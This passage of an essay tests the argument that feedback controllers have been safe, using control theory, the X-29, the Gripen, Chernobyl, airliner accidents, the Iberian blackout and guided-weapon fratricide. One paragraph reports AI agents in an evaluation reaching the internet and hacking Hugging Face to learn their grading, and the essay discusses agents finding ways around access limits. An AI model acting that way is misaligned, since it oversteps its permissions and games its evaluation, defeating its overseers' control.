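where ω is the frequency in radians per second and j is the square root of −1. In words, if one adds up the logarithm of the sensitivity over all frequencies, the total depends only on how unstable the plant is. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it makes things worse. For a stable plant with a stable controller the total is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies costs an equal deterioration at others. For an unstable plant the total is positive, and the deterioration always outweighs the improvement. (The formula assumes that the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, and unstable poles in the controller count too.)

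Stein suggests calling the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Engineers also compare the effect to a waterbed, which rises in one place when someone presses down on another.

Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy show the effect in *What's New is What's Old*, using a controller for a satellite's reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by speeding up or slowing down. Making the controller respond 50% faster than the original design improved its rejection of slow disturbances but raised the worst amplification at other frequencies from 1.92 to 3.29. They found that, for some satellites, the steadiest pointing comes from a controller noticeably slower than the usual margins would allow.

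Stein argues that designers cannot spread the dirt unnoticeably thinly over the infinite range of high frequencies, because the hardware would have to respond very precisely at all those frequencies, and no physical hardware does. Above some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, designers can count on the response becoming weak but not on its exact form. Nearly all the dirt therefore has to go below that frequency.

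### The X-29

Stein's main example is the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it unstable to gain efficiency at supersonic speeds, and it was even less stable at lower speeds. Stein gives it an unstable pole of 6 radians per second, so a small change in pitch would double about every 0.12 seconds if nothing corrected it. He compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

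To find the best that any controller could do, Stein assumes a simple shape for the sensitivity. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the highest frequency at which the pilot needs good performance, then stays at its peak value M up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and is 1 beyond that. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

M = exp[(πp + Ω₁) / Ωₐ]

For the X-29, p is 6, Ω₁ is 3 and Ωₐ is about 40 radians per second. The exponent is (18.85 + 3) / 40 = 0.546, and M is about 1.73, close to the 1.75 that Stein reports. This peak guarantees a phase margin of only about 34 degrees. The best realisable design that Stein derived from the same shape reached 35 degrees, well short of the usual 45. To guarantee 45 degrees, M could be no more than about 1.31, which would require either an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second or an aircraft less than half as unstable.

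Several teams had worked on the problem with advanced design software but never found an acceptable controller. In the spoken lecture, which Grauer quotes, Stein recalled that the teams "argued for years" about which of them was doing something wrong. He said they could have learned from a short calculation at the start that the aircraft would be marginal. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification for it. It then completed 374 test flights without an accident.

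Grauer later checked Stein's figures against detailed NASA models of the X-29. He agreed that 40 radians per second was a suitable value for the available bandwidth, but disagreed with Stein's explanation that airframe bending and computer speed limited it. Grauer found that the airframe began to bend only at about 70 radians per second and that the computers were fast enough. The limit came mainly from slow actuators, and the control law had partly compensated for them, raising the available bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second. Stein was therefore wrong to treat this bandwidth as a fixed property of the hardware, since control design can change it within limits.

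The six models, which cover three flight conditions, have unstable poles of up to 5.2 radians per second, somewhat below Stein's 6. For the most unstable condition, Stein's formula gives a peak of about 1.6, but the models have peaks of 2.7 with the main controller and 2.0 with the backup. The real aircraft was less robust than his calculation suggests, and Grauer regards the method as useful for insight but too imprecise for design. NASA still faces this difficulty with its new X-59, which is only about half as unstable as the X-29 but has an airframe that starts to bend at about half the frequency. NASA again had to work out lower requirements.

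An unstable aircraft has two gain margins, one for a controller response that is too strong and one for a response that is too weak. So turning the controller down could be fatal, and switching it off would not make the aircraft safe.

### The Gripen and Chernobyl

The Saab Gripen, a Swedish fighter, was about half as unstable as the X-29. One of its prototypes, which had three digital control channels and three analogue backups, crashed on landing in February 1989, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. Stein discussed the crash in a talk later that year, relying on press reports because the official inquiry was not complete. He said that the hardware had apparently not failed, and that the control laws had become unstable because the control surfaces could move only so fast. In notes added in 2003, he wrote that the cause had been oscillations involving limits on the actuators. A redesigned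 version crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons, and a further redesign succeeded.

With an unstable plant, feedback can recover only from deviations below a certain size. If a deviation of x degrees grows by 6x degrees per second and the controller can push it back by at most 30 degrees per second, no control law can correct a deviation beyond 5 degrees, because it grows faster than the controller can reduce it. A limit on how fast the actuator moves has a similar effect, because large corrections then arrive late and use up the phase margin. In Stein's simulation of an aircraft like the X-29, the aircraft overshot widely after small commands and then settled, but slightly larger commands led to complete loss of control. The heater in the cold room also reached its limit, but because a room is a stable plant, it only got cold. Spare channels could not have saved the Gripen, since a working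 spare with the same control law would have produced the same error.

The other accident Stein discusses is the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl. He argues that no valve or electronic part failed, and that the control system itself, in which he includes the operators and their rules, drove the reactor into a state from which it could not recover. Reisch (2007), in *Nuclear Reactor Control*, explains that the basic equations of a chain reaction are unstable, but that in common reactors the fuel and the moderator, which slows the neutrons, counteract a rise in power. The Chernobyl design had too little of this protection at low power. Water absorbed some of the neutrons, so as more of it turned to steam, the reaction grew stronger and made more steam.

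According to Stein, the rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. During preparations for an electrical test, an operator neglected to switch on the automatic power control, and power fell to 30 megawatts. The operators brought it back to 200 by pulling out control rods until only six to eight remained in the core, though regulations required at least 30. They also disabled two sets of automatic shutdown circuits. When the test began and the steam increased, the power controller inserted all its available rods at full speed, but they were too few and too slow. Stein estimates that the unstable pole was between 1.5 and 2 radians per second, so power was doubling in less than half a second. Power reached an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

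Stein drew on notes from a seminar about the accident and warned that the simplified interpretation was his own. A 1992 inquiry for the International Atomic Energy Agency gave more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly strengthen the reaction as they entered the core. If so, "too few and too slow" is an incomplete explanation. This does not weaken Stein's main criticism, that the designers relied on written rules to keep the reactor out of a dangerous region when they could have built hardware to enforce them. The operators could also turn off the shutdown circuits, a privilege their task did not require. Stein believes those circuits would have saved the plant if the operators had been unable to turn them off.

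### Who gets the credit for a narrow tool

Narayanan and Kapoor credit tight scoping for the safety of fast controllers, but those who credit narrowness could cite the same method. Engineers can reply that people make tools narrow. Someone had to decide that the thermostat would control one heater and how big that heater would be. If narrowness keeps controllers safe, engineers designed it in and can do so again.

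But most of the methods in this section depend on the controller already being narrow. Engineers can calculate Maxwell's poles only because the controller follows a known rule. They can estimate a failure rate for each part because there are few parts with few jobs, and a cut-out at 28 °C is enough because a thermostat does not search for ways around it. Some of these assumptions are less reliable for adaptive and learned controllers, even when the task stays narrow.

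The accidents show that a controller with a narrow goal and very little competence can still cause a disaster. Better engineering might have prevented both accidents. But the argument from controllers concerns a different danger, that a controller will work against people to reach its setpoint. No controller has done this, and it is much harder to credit engineering for that. Stability margins, voting and integrity levels deal with instability, broken parts and design mistakes. None addresses a machine that searches for ways around its limits, and engineers had no such machine to deal with. These methods therefore give little reason to suspect that good engineering has hidden a danger that goals pose by themselves.

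A thermostat's scope is tight because it has no ability to do things like read its owner's email, and nobody has to maintain that limit. An AI agent under least privilege may have the ability and lack only the permission. Its limit then depends on passwords, network settings and the people who manage them, and has to hold even if the agent is good at finding their mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor took up this difficulty in September 2026 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that known methods of control would have prevented this. They also say that securing AI agents is not a solved problem and takes more than applying 30-year-old security methods to a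 new domain. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capability if companies invest enough in it. Someone who thinks controllers were safe because they were narrow would prefer Aguirre's proposal, which is not to give an agent such broad abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will keep growing and would restrict what the agent can reach, so their case depends on restrictions that a very capable agent cannot get around.

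## How safe autopilots and industrial controllers have been

The argument from controllers assumes that they have been safe, but "safe" can mean at least three things. It can mean that accidents are rare for the amount of use, which is the usual sense for airlines and regulators. It can also mean that an accident harms only the people nearby, or that the technology does no damage on the scale of a whole civilisation. Kitchen knives are unsafe only in the first sense, because they often injure people. Nuclear reactors have few accidents, but the fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders.

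The argument depends on the third sense of "safe", because it addresses the fear that machines will work against people and do harm too great to repair. A low accident rate does not establish this kind of safety. A machine that failed once in a billion uses would still be unsafe if that one failure ended civilisation, and accident statistics could not include the failure because nobody would be left to record it. The better reason to think thermostats and autopilots are safe in this sense is that engineers know how little these devices can affect.

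Ordinary accidents still matter to the argument because they show how controllers fail and whether any controller failed by working against the people in charge.

### Accidents per flight

Aviation keeps the best records. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died. The rate of fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 to one per 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025.

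The two largest aircraft makers publish their own accident counts. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers jets heavier than about 27 tonnes and excludes those built in China and the former Soviet Union. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers jets with more than 40 seats and counts only accidents that kill or seriously injure someone or destroy the aircraft.

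| Count for 2025 | Flights (millions) | Accidents | Accidents per million flights | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | 38.7 | 51 | 1.32 | 8 |
| Boeing | 33.1 | 36 | 1.09 | 3 |
| Airbus | 35.2 | 6 (aircraft destroyed) | 0.17 | 3 |

The UN's aviation agency, quoted by Human Progress, gives 2.2 accidents per million departures for the same year. Its definition of an accident includes turbulence injuries, which Boeing leaves out unless someone dies. Both manufacturers also omit the deadliest accident of 2025, the crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet determined its cause.

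These figures are not accident rates for autopilots, because they include burst tyres, bird strikes and collisions on the ground, and because pilots supervise the autopilot throughout. Only one of Boeing's 36 short accident descriptions for 2025 mentions an autopilot. In that accident, a Boeing 787 strayed from its altitude after the autopilot disconnected, and one person was seriously injured.

Accident rates by phase of flight are not much more help in judging how safe autopilots are. Cruise takes up 57% of the time on a typical flight and accounts for 10% of fatal accidents, while landing takes 1% of the time and accounts for 35%, which makes landing about 200 times as dangerous per minute. Autopilots do most of the flying in cruise and pilots usually land by hand, but the two rates are not a fair comparison of autopilots with pilots, because an aircraft near the ground has much less time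 and room to recover from a problem.

### Aircraft with and without envelope protection

Flight-envelope protection in fly-by-wire aircraft is a better comparison. In these aircraft, computers receive the pilot's commands as electrical signals and move the control surfaces. They can also measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Flight-envelope protection uses feedback to keep the angle, the speed and similar quantities within limits, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

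Airbus sorts jets into four generations. The third, which entered service from 1980, has electronic displays and computers that manage navigation. The fourth, from 1988, adds fly-by-wire and envelope protection, which is meant to prevent loss of control in flight. Averaged over the last ten years, the third generation had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and the fourth had 0.04. The rate of fatal accidents caused by loss of control in flight is 91% lower in the fourth generation, which has had none in the last ten years. The fourth generation has made over 293 million flights, too many for luck to plausibly explain its record.

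But much else changed over the same decades. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. From the 1970s airlines began training crews to work together and question each other's decisions, and later they adopted formal systems for finding hazards before they caused accidents. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the fatal accident rate had already fallen from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to less than 5 in 1969, long before any airliner had envelope protection.

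Some of the gains came from equipment that does not control the aircraft. Between the second and third generations, the rate of crashes in which a working aircraft flew into the ground fell by 87%. Airbus attributes this to better navigation displays and to a system that warns pilots of terrain ahead but leaves them to climb away from it.

Accident rates also depend on the airline. IATA gives a five-year average of 5.37 accidents per million jet flights for African carriers and 0.14 for those of North Asia, a ratio of 38 to 1. The accident rates of third- and fourth-generation aircraft differ by a ratio of less than 4 to 1. If the airlines with the best training also tend to buy the newest aircraft, some of that difference is due to the airlines.

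One can make a rough allowance for all this. Envelope protection does little to stop aircraft running off runways, yet fatal accidents of that kind were also 60% rarer in the fourth generation. Suppose that other improvements would have reduced loss of control by the same 60%, leaving 40% of the old rate. The actual rate is 9% of the old one. Protection would then have removed about three quarters of what remained:

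1 − 0.09 / 0.40 ≈ 0.78

This is only a rough estimate, because some newer Airbus aircraft also have a system that helps to prevent runway overruns. The data also favour the newer aircraft in two ways. Airbus has an interest in the result, since it made the aircraft that flew 79% of fourth-generation flights. And the category "loss of control in flight" excludes accidents caused mainly by a failed system or component, so a crash caused by the protection itself might be counted elsewhere. Even so, protection very probably saves many lives.

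### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam with two feedback loops running. The autothrottle adjusted engine power to hold the chosen speed, and the autopilot moved the elevators to keep the aircraft on the glide path. At about 1,950 feet, the left radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, began to show −8 feet.

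The autothrottle used the left altimeter, which was faulty, and reduced the engines to idle as it is designed to do just before touchdown. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which worked. As the speed fell, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the glide path, which slowed the aircraft further. The crew did not notice in time, partly because they had joined the glide path from above and expected low power anyway.

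When the stall warning went off, the first officer pushed the throttles forward. But the captain then took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still engaged, pulled the throttles back to idle. By the time the crew had disconnected the autothrottle and applied full power, the aircraft was too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

The Dutch Safety Board found that the same altimeter fault had occurred on two other recent flights of this aircraft, and both landed safely. Newer autothrottle software compared the two altimeters before closing the throttles, but the aircraft's older computer could not run it. The US regulator later required airlines to replace such computers.

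### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when its nose dropped sharply twice within three minutes, throwing people and trolleys into the ceiling. Of the 315 people on board, 119 were injured, 12 of them seriously, but nobody died. The autopilot had already disconnected, and the flight envelope protection system had pushed the nose down.

One of three units that supply flight data had started to send false spikes in the angle of attack. The aircraft's designers had foreseen isolated spikes, so after detecting one, the flight control computers ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as real. They then calculated that the aircraft was about to stall and commanded the nose down, which is the right response to a real stall.

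Airbus rewrote the software that processes these readings. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau noted that the design flaw had affected an aircraft's path only once in 28 million flight hours on this type and the closely related A340. One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, which could be anywhere from about one in 5 million hours to one in 1.1 billion, with 95% confidence. Even with this many flight hours, that range barely includes the regulators' target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

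### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, whose larger engines tended to lift the nose at high angles of attack. Boeing had added a function called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like older 737s. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

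MCAS is only partly a feedback controller. It compared the measured angle of attack with a threshold, and lowering the nose would normally bring the angle back below that threshold. But it moved the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in one go, over about nine seconds, and did not continuously adjust its action to the remaining error as a proportional controller would. Feedback determined whether it repeated the movement. If a pilot moved the tail back with the trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and acted again if the reading was still high.

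On both flights MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor. On the Lion Air aircraft the left sensor, which a repair shop had calibrated wrongly, read 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian aircraft the left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, for reasons that Ethiopian and American investigators still dispute. Moving the tail could not bring these false readings below the threshold. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

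Boeing changed MCAS in three ways before the aircraft returned to service. The system now compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it can move the tail only as far as the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. The suspected cause was one of the computers that turn pilot or autopilot commands into movements of the elevators and ailerons. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in computers running a recent version of the software.

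On 28 November Airbus asked airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, and the European regulator ordered them to do so before the aircraft carried passengers again. On most of them, mechanics only had to reinstall the previous software, which took a few hours. Within three days, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

Here the sensors were apparently fine and the data went wrong inside the computer. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout, and the aircraft lost only a little height. If the suspected cause is right, the autopilot's feedback loop limited the damage from a fault in the equipment that carried out its commands.

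### Factories and refineries

No one knows the accident rate of industrial controllers, because no one counts how many there are or how long they run. The best-known study, HSE's *Out of control* (2003), looks only at failures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, first published its analysis in 1995 and kept it unchanged in the second edition. It covers 34 incidents, and FMLink gives their primary causes:

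| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

A specification states what a control system has to do and under what conditions. If it is wrong, a system that meets it exactly can still cause an accident. The 44% share for specification errors is based on about 15 incidents, so the true share could easily be 30% or 60%. The sample also leaves out faults caught before they did harm. Even so, it makes it hard to blame most failures on worn-out parts.

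O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a plant that used its ordinary water supply for firefighting. An alarm was supposed to sound if the supply pressure fell, so that staff could bring in another source. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up and the alarm did not sound. The instrument measured pressure correctly, but its designers had wanted it to detect whether water was available.

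HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)* names failure to control process conditions as a main or underlying cause of many major accidents, including those at Texas City and Buncefield in 2005. At the Texas City refinery, a level gauge showed the liquid in a tower falling while the tower was overfilling, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a tank gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in, and a separate switch meant to stop the flow failed.

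### The Iberian blackout

Controllers can also cause trouble together when each is doing its own job. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. An official panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from unaffected grid companies, published its conclusions in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The panel found no single cause, but most of the factors it lists concern voltage control.

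Voltage in a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while lightly loaded lines raise it.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A solar plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 at 50 megawatts, regardless of the voltage. A plant that controlled voltage would absorb more when the voltage was too high. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the power industry, noted that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used it.

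Late that morning the grid began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations with an agreed procedure, but this left some lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Operators could lower it with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but had disconnected some of them while the voltage was low. Staff had to reconnect them manually, which took time, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. According to pv magazine, operators had no live display of the gap between what they needed and what the generators supplied.

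Generators have protective devices that disconnect them if the voltage gets too high. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, and Meyer-Tien reports that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, so there was almost no margin. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada. The plants that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The grid lost another 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later. Each disconnection protected one plant's equipment but made the next disconnection more likely, so together the protective devices formed a positive feedback loop that nobody had designed.

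When the frequency of a grid falls, automatic systems disconnect customers as a last resort to bring demand back into line with supply. These systems worked, but they did not prevent the blackout. The problem was excess voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage because the lines then carry less power. At 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Portugal had its power back after about 12 hours and Spain after almost 16.

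The blackout began with a few plants in the south of Spain and spread across two countries, so it is a poor example of harm that stays local. But ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe, probably because the lines to France had disconnected. Automatic disconnection therefore spread the failure within Spain but also helped to contain it. The repair partly involved changing the specification. According to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*, Spanish authorities revised the grid rules on 12 June 2025 so that renewable plants could help to control voltage.

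UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. Some commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia or on renewable energy as such.

### What the accidents show about goals

In most of these cases the controller did what it was designed to do, but with a false measurement or the wrong specification. The autothrottle on the Turkish Airlines flight closed the throttles because the altimeter wrongly showed that the aircraft was on the ground. The Spanish solar plants held their specified ratio exactly while the voltage went out of control. The exceptions include the A320, whose data was apparently corrupted after it was measured, and the Gripen fighter, which crashed because its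 control surfaces moved too slowly.

To judge whether a controller's goal was at fault, we can ask whether the accident would still have happened with the same goal and correct measurements. With the correct altitude, the Turkish jet's autothrottle would have held the chosen speed. With correct angles of attack, the Qantas jet would have flown level and MCAS would have stayed inactive on both MAX flights. Spain's solar plants had accurate measurements but were regulating the wrong thing, so their goal could fairly be called wrong, though only in the sense that people had chosen it badly.

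Bad measurements may become more common in aviation because some people now create them on purpose. IATA reports that incidents of GPS spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, were 193% more frequent in 2025 than in 2023. Aircraft have other ways to determine their position, which they need because a controller with only one source of information has nothing to check it against.

Having a goal did some harm in these accidents. The Turkish Airlines autothrottle moved the throttle lever back after the pilot pushed it, whereas a lever with no controller attached would have stayed in place. MCAS undid the Lion Air crew's corrections again and again, because each time the angle-of-attack reading was still too high. Feedback controllers are meant to keep correcting, and a cruise control that stopped after the first hill would be useless. But a controller with a false measurement keeps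 repeating its mistake while people try to correct it. A simple device that made the same mistake once would have been much easier to deal with. One of Boeing's repairs made MCAS less persistent by letting it act only once each time the angle of attack rises.

The premise that no controller has worked against its users needs more careful wording, because in an everyday sense MCAS did work against the pilots. But it did nothing to keep them from turning it off. It had no information about what the pilots wanted, and it responded to their corrections in a fixed way. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched the motor off, but at their speed the air pressed so hard on the tail that they could not move it by hand. They switched the motor back on,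 and MCAS acted again.

Persistence toward a goal helped to kill 346 people on the two Boeing 737 MAX flights, which counts somewhat against the view that goals play no part in danger. But the accidents do not support the fear that a goal by itself leads a machine to protect its ability to pursue that goal. Controllers often persisted in the accidents, but none found a new way to do so.

### What would measure the risk better

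Accident statistics do not separate out crashes in which an automatic function acted on a false reading. Boeing lists the Ethiopian crash under component failure. Its table for Asia and the Pacific has no fatal accident in that category, so the Lion Air crash must be in another, almost certainly loss of control in flight, even though the two crashes had nearly the same cause. A category for automatic responses to false readings would let researchers count these accidents directly.

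Counting near misses would help even more, because they are far more common than crashes. The Turkish aircraft had two on recent flights, and the Lion Air aircraft had one the day before. If a type of sensor gave a seriously false reading once in 100,000 flights, and the crew or another system caught 99 out of 100, accidents would happen once in 10 million flights. An airline with a million flights a year would probably wait years for its first accident, but it would see about ten false readings every year and could learn from them which safeguards worked.

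In industry, there is no figure for how many times safety functions that act only occasionally have had to act. HSE's *Control systems* defines "occasionally" as no more than once a year. If a company recorded 2,000 times when a cut-out should have acted, and it failed to act on four of them, the failure rate would be 0.2%. No such rate can be calculated from the 34 incidents in *Out of control*, because nobody recorded the times when similar systems worked.

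Accidents can't be categorized reliably until they have been investigated. IATA found that states had met their obligations to complete reports for only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023, and for 19% in Africa, which also has the highest accident rate. For judging the safety of goal-directed controllers, the most useful addition to each report would be a standard entry on whether the controller undid people's corrections, how many times, and whether switching it off worked.

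## Guided weapons that hit their own side

Guided missiles and torpedoes are hard cases for anyone who thinks feedback controllers have a safe record, because people build them to destroy things. Someone making that argument can't simply leave weapons out, because the 1943 paper "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" used a target-seeking torpedo as its example of a machine with an intrinsic purpose.

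### What a safe weapon is

People usually call a weapon safe when it does what its users intend and does not harm them. This is the sense that matters for the argument from controllers, although the people the weapon is aimed at would not call it safe. The US Defense Department calls the opposite an "unintended engagement", meaning a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, whether friendly troops or civilians. The defence analyst Scharre (2016) discusses such engagements at length in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*.

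Scharre judges an autonomous system by its damage potential, the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and how closely people supervise the system. He points out that a household thermostat is fully autonomous whenever the occupants are out. It can run unattended for a week with little risk. Many torpedoes are equally unsupervised after launch, but they can sink a ship within a few minutes.

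### How a missile homes on a target

If a sailor sees another ship at a constant bearing while the distance shrinks, the two ships are going to collide. Sailors use this rule to avoid collisions, and missile designers use it to cause them. When the line of sight from missile to target keeps turning, the missile is on course to miss. A method called proportional navigation makes the missile turn in the same direction, with an acceleration of

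N × closing speed × turning rate of the line of sight

where N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. Suppose that N is 4, the missile and target are closing at 1,000 metres per second, and the line of sight is turning at 0.01 radians (a little over half a degree) per second. The command is then

4 × 1,000 m/s × 0.01 rad/s = 40 m/s²

or about four times the acceleration of gravity, roughly at right angles to the line of sight.

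If the target is 10 kilometres away, the missile has ten seconds left and would miss by about a kilometre without turning. If the target flies straight and the missile responds instantly, then five seconds later the line of sight is turning at a quarter of its earlier rate and the commanded acceleration has dropped to 10 m/s². If the missile stopped turning at that point, it would miss by only about 60 metres. This is an ordinary feedback loop in which the turning rate is the error and the setpoint is zero.

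The formula doesn't include who owns the target, so a friendly aircraft in the same place and at the same speed would produce the same 40 m/s². Something outside the formula has to pick the target, such as a pilot, a radar crew or a rule built into the missile's seeker. A guided weapon can therefore fail by steering badly or by steering accurately toward the wrong target.

### Torpedoes that came back

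On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang was on the surface in the Formosa Strait, attacking a transport. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS-306)*, the first torpedo ran straight, but the second, the last on board, curved sharply to the left, broke the surface and circled. The captain called for emergency speed. A U.S. Navy damage report records that the torpedo hit the hull beside the after torpedo room. USSVI's *USS Tang (SS-306)*, a page by American submarine veterans, states that it hit about 20 seconds after firing. The page reports 78 dead and nine survivors, whom the Japanese took prisoner.

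A gyroscope was meant to hold this torpedo on a set course, but the steering failed. The torpedo had no homing system and hit Tang only because Tang lay on the circle it ran. The fault was entirely in pursuing the goal of holding the set course. The torpedo destroyed itself, so nobody could examine it to find out which part had failed.

The T5, or Zaunkönig, a torpedo carried by German submarines, could in principle home on the submarine that fired it. Two underwater microphones controlled its rudder to steer it toward the sound of a ship's propellers. McLachlan, in *Did This U-boat Sink Herself With One of Her Own Torpedoes?*, a popular history article, reports that the submarine U-862 had to crash-dive to 200 feet and go silent to stop one of its own torpedoes from homing on it. The steering worked as designed in that case, but it was following the wrong target.

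There is one reported near miss but no confirmed case of a T5 sinking the submarine that fired it, and the evidence for the suspected sinkings is weak. U-972 sent its last message in December 1943, and nobody has found the wreck. McLachlan considers an Allied attack and one of its own torpedoes equally possible causes. U-377 was long suspected to be another case. In its last report, on 15 January 1944, its crew claimed to have attacked a group of ships with homing torpedoes. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, recent research favours an Allied attack two days later, close to where the submarine should have been.

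### The Patriot and the Tornado

The best-documented cases involve Patriot, an American air defence system that US forces used mainly against ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

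Patriot identified such missiles by their flight path and by the lack of a reply from IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a device that answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the crew did not know about. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded that code. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

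US Central Command emphasised the broken device. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the command's conclusion that the crew followed the rules and was not negligent. The British board agreed that a reply would have prevented the launch, but listed seven other contributory factors. One was that the classification criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world when the known threat came from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The British account is more useful for preventing another accident, because some devices will always break. The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, an Australian Army article, similarly concludes that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them.

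### The second look that failed

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a chance to check each target before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that batteries therefore kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

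On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The system shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The official summary differs from Hawley's version. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and became more confident because the others agreed. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version better explains how an officer could start an attack without meaning to, but the two are partly compatible, since he considers the order to ready the launchers effectively an order to fire. In both versions,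 the fault was in choosing the target. Neither account of the F/A-18 describes a failure of the interceptors' steering, and in the Tornado's case they plainly hit what the system had aimed at.

Hawley traces the trouble to the automatic mode's origins. Engineers had adapted its control logic from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be in the way. Early studies found the mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when Patriot entered service in the 1980s, crews had instructions not to use it. After using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it in conditions it was not designed for.

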